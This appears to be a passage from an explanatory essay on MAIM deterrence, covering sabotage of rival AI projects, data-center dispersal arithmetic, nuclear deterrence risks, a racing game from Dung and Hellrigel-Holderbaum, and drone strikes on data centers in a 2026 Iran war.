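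No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's leading AI project, even after OpenAI announced a model with "Critical" hacking abilities. Rivals may not yet see such models as a bid for dominance, or they may have attacked without anyone recognizing it. States may also tolerate much more than MAIM predicts, as they have tolerated one another's spying.

### Spreading out the computers

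A developer could protect a project by dividing it among several sites. Suppose a project has four data centers and can continue with any two, so an attacker has to disable at least three. If each cyberattack has a 30 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of stopping the project falls from 30 percent with a single site to about 8 percent with four. If each missile strike has an 80 percent chance of working, the chance of stopping the project stays at about 80 percent.

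Dispersal would therefore weaken the milder attacks but leave the violent ones effective. Beijing would have to fire several missiles at the American homeland to achieve what a single hacking operation might once have done. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that cyberattacks will usually make missiles unnecessary, but the four-site example gives a reason to doubt this. They suggest that inspections by AI could still help if development eventually needs fewer computers or less centralized ones.

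Once developers have trained a model, they can copy it to other computers within hours, so destroying the original data center no longer removes it. An attacker therefore has to act before training ends, when it knows least about what the model will be able to do. Perishable access creates the same pressure to strike early, but the stakes are higher here. Mild forms of sabotage would help, because a government could use them early without starting a war.

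### The nuclear danger

AI dominance would be most frightening if it threatened a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI that could locate submarines or mobile missile launchers, or run a defense that stops every missile. In the earlier calculation, if an American first strike destroyed 90 percent of 400 Chinese warheads, about 32 would reach the United States. If AI helped American forces destroy 99 percent, only about three would arrive (400 × 0.01 × 0.8), before counting any missile defense. Chinese leaders who expected this might see an American data center as a threat to their nuclear deterrent.

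*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats preventive war as one of several catastrophic risks of an AI race. The paper uses AGI to mean AI at least as capable as the best people in every mental field. If governments believe that AGI would bring dominance, they have an incentive to fight before a rival gets it. The incentive is greater when the rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI against them.

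Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international cooperation, but allow that carefully designed deterrence might help. They question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. If it could not, countries would have less reason to enter the race that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to prevent. Rivals would also have much less reason to risk a war by attacking, so MAIM could fail.

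Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual case for racing to develop AI with a simple game. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Racing gives a country a higher score whatever its rival does. But if a rival that stays out of the race can sabotage a lone racer with probability s, leaving the racer with nothing, racing alone is worth 4 × (1 − s), which is less than 3 if s is above 0.25. A fairly modest chance of sabotage could thus keep both countries from racing, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of their numbers matters. The game also leaves out the possibility that sabotage leads to nuclear war.

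### Data centers in the Iran war

Data centers have already been attacked in a war, though not to stop the development of superintelligence. In the first days of the Iran war in 2026, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Cloud services in the region failed, and Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere.

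The strikes show that drones can put a large data center out of service. They do not test MAIM, because the targets were commercial facilities in countries that host American forces, and Iran was already under attack. The strikes also came amid many other Iranian strikes on the Gulf states, so nobody can separate the response to them from the rest of the war.

In a war over Taiwan, China could have ordinary military reasons to attack American data centers, since the same data center may serve the armed forces, banks and AI developers. Washington would have to judge whether Beijing wanted to slow the American fleet, hurt the economy or stop an AI project. A strike on a data center's power plant would be even harder to interpret, because it could also cut off electricity to homes and military bases.
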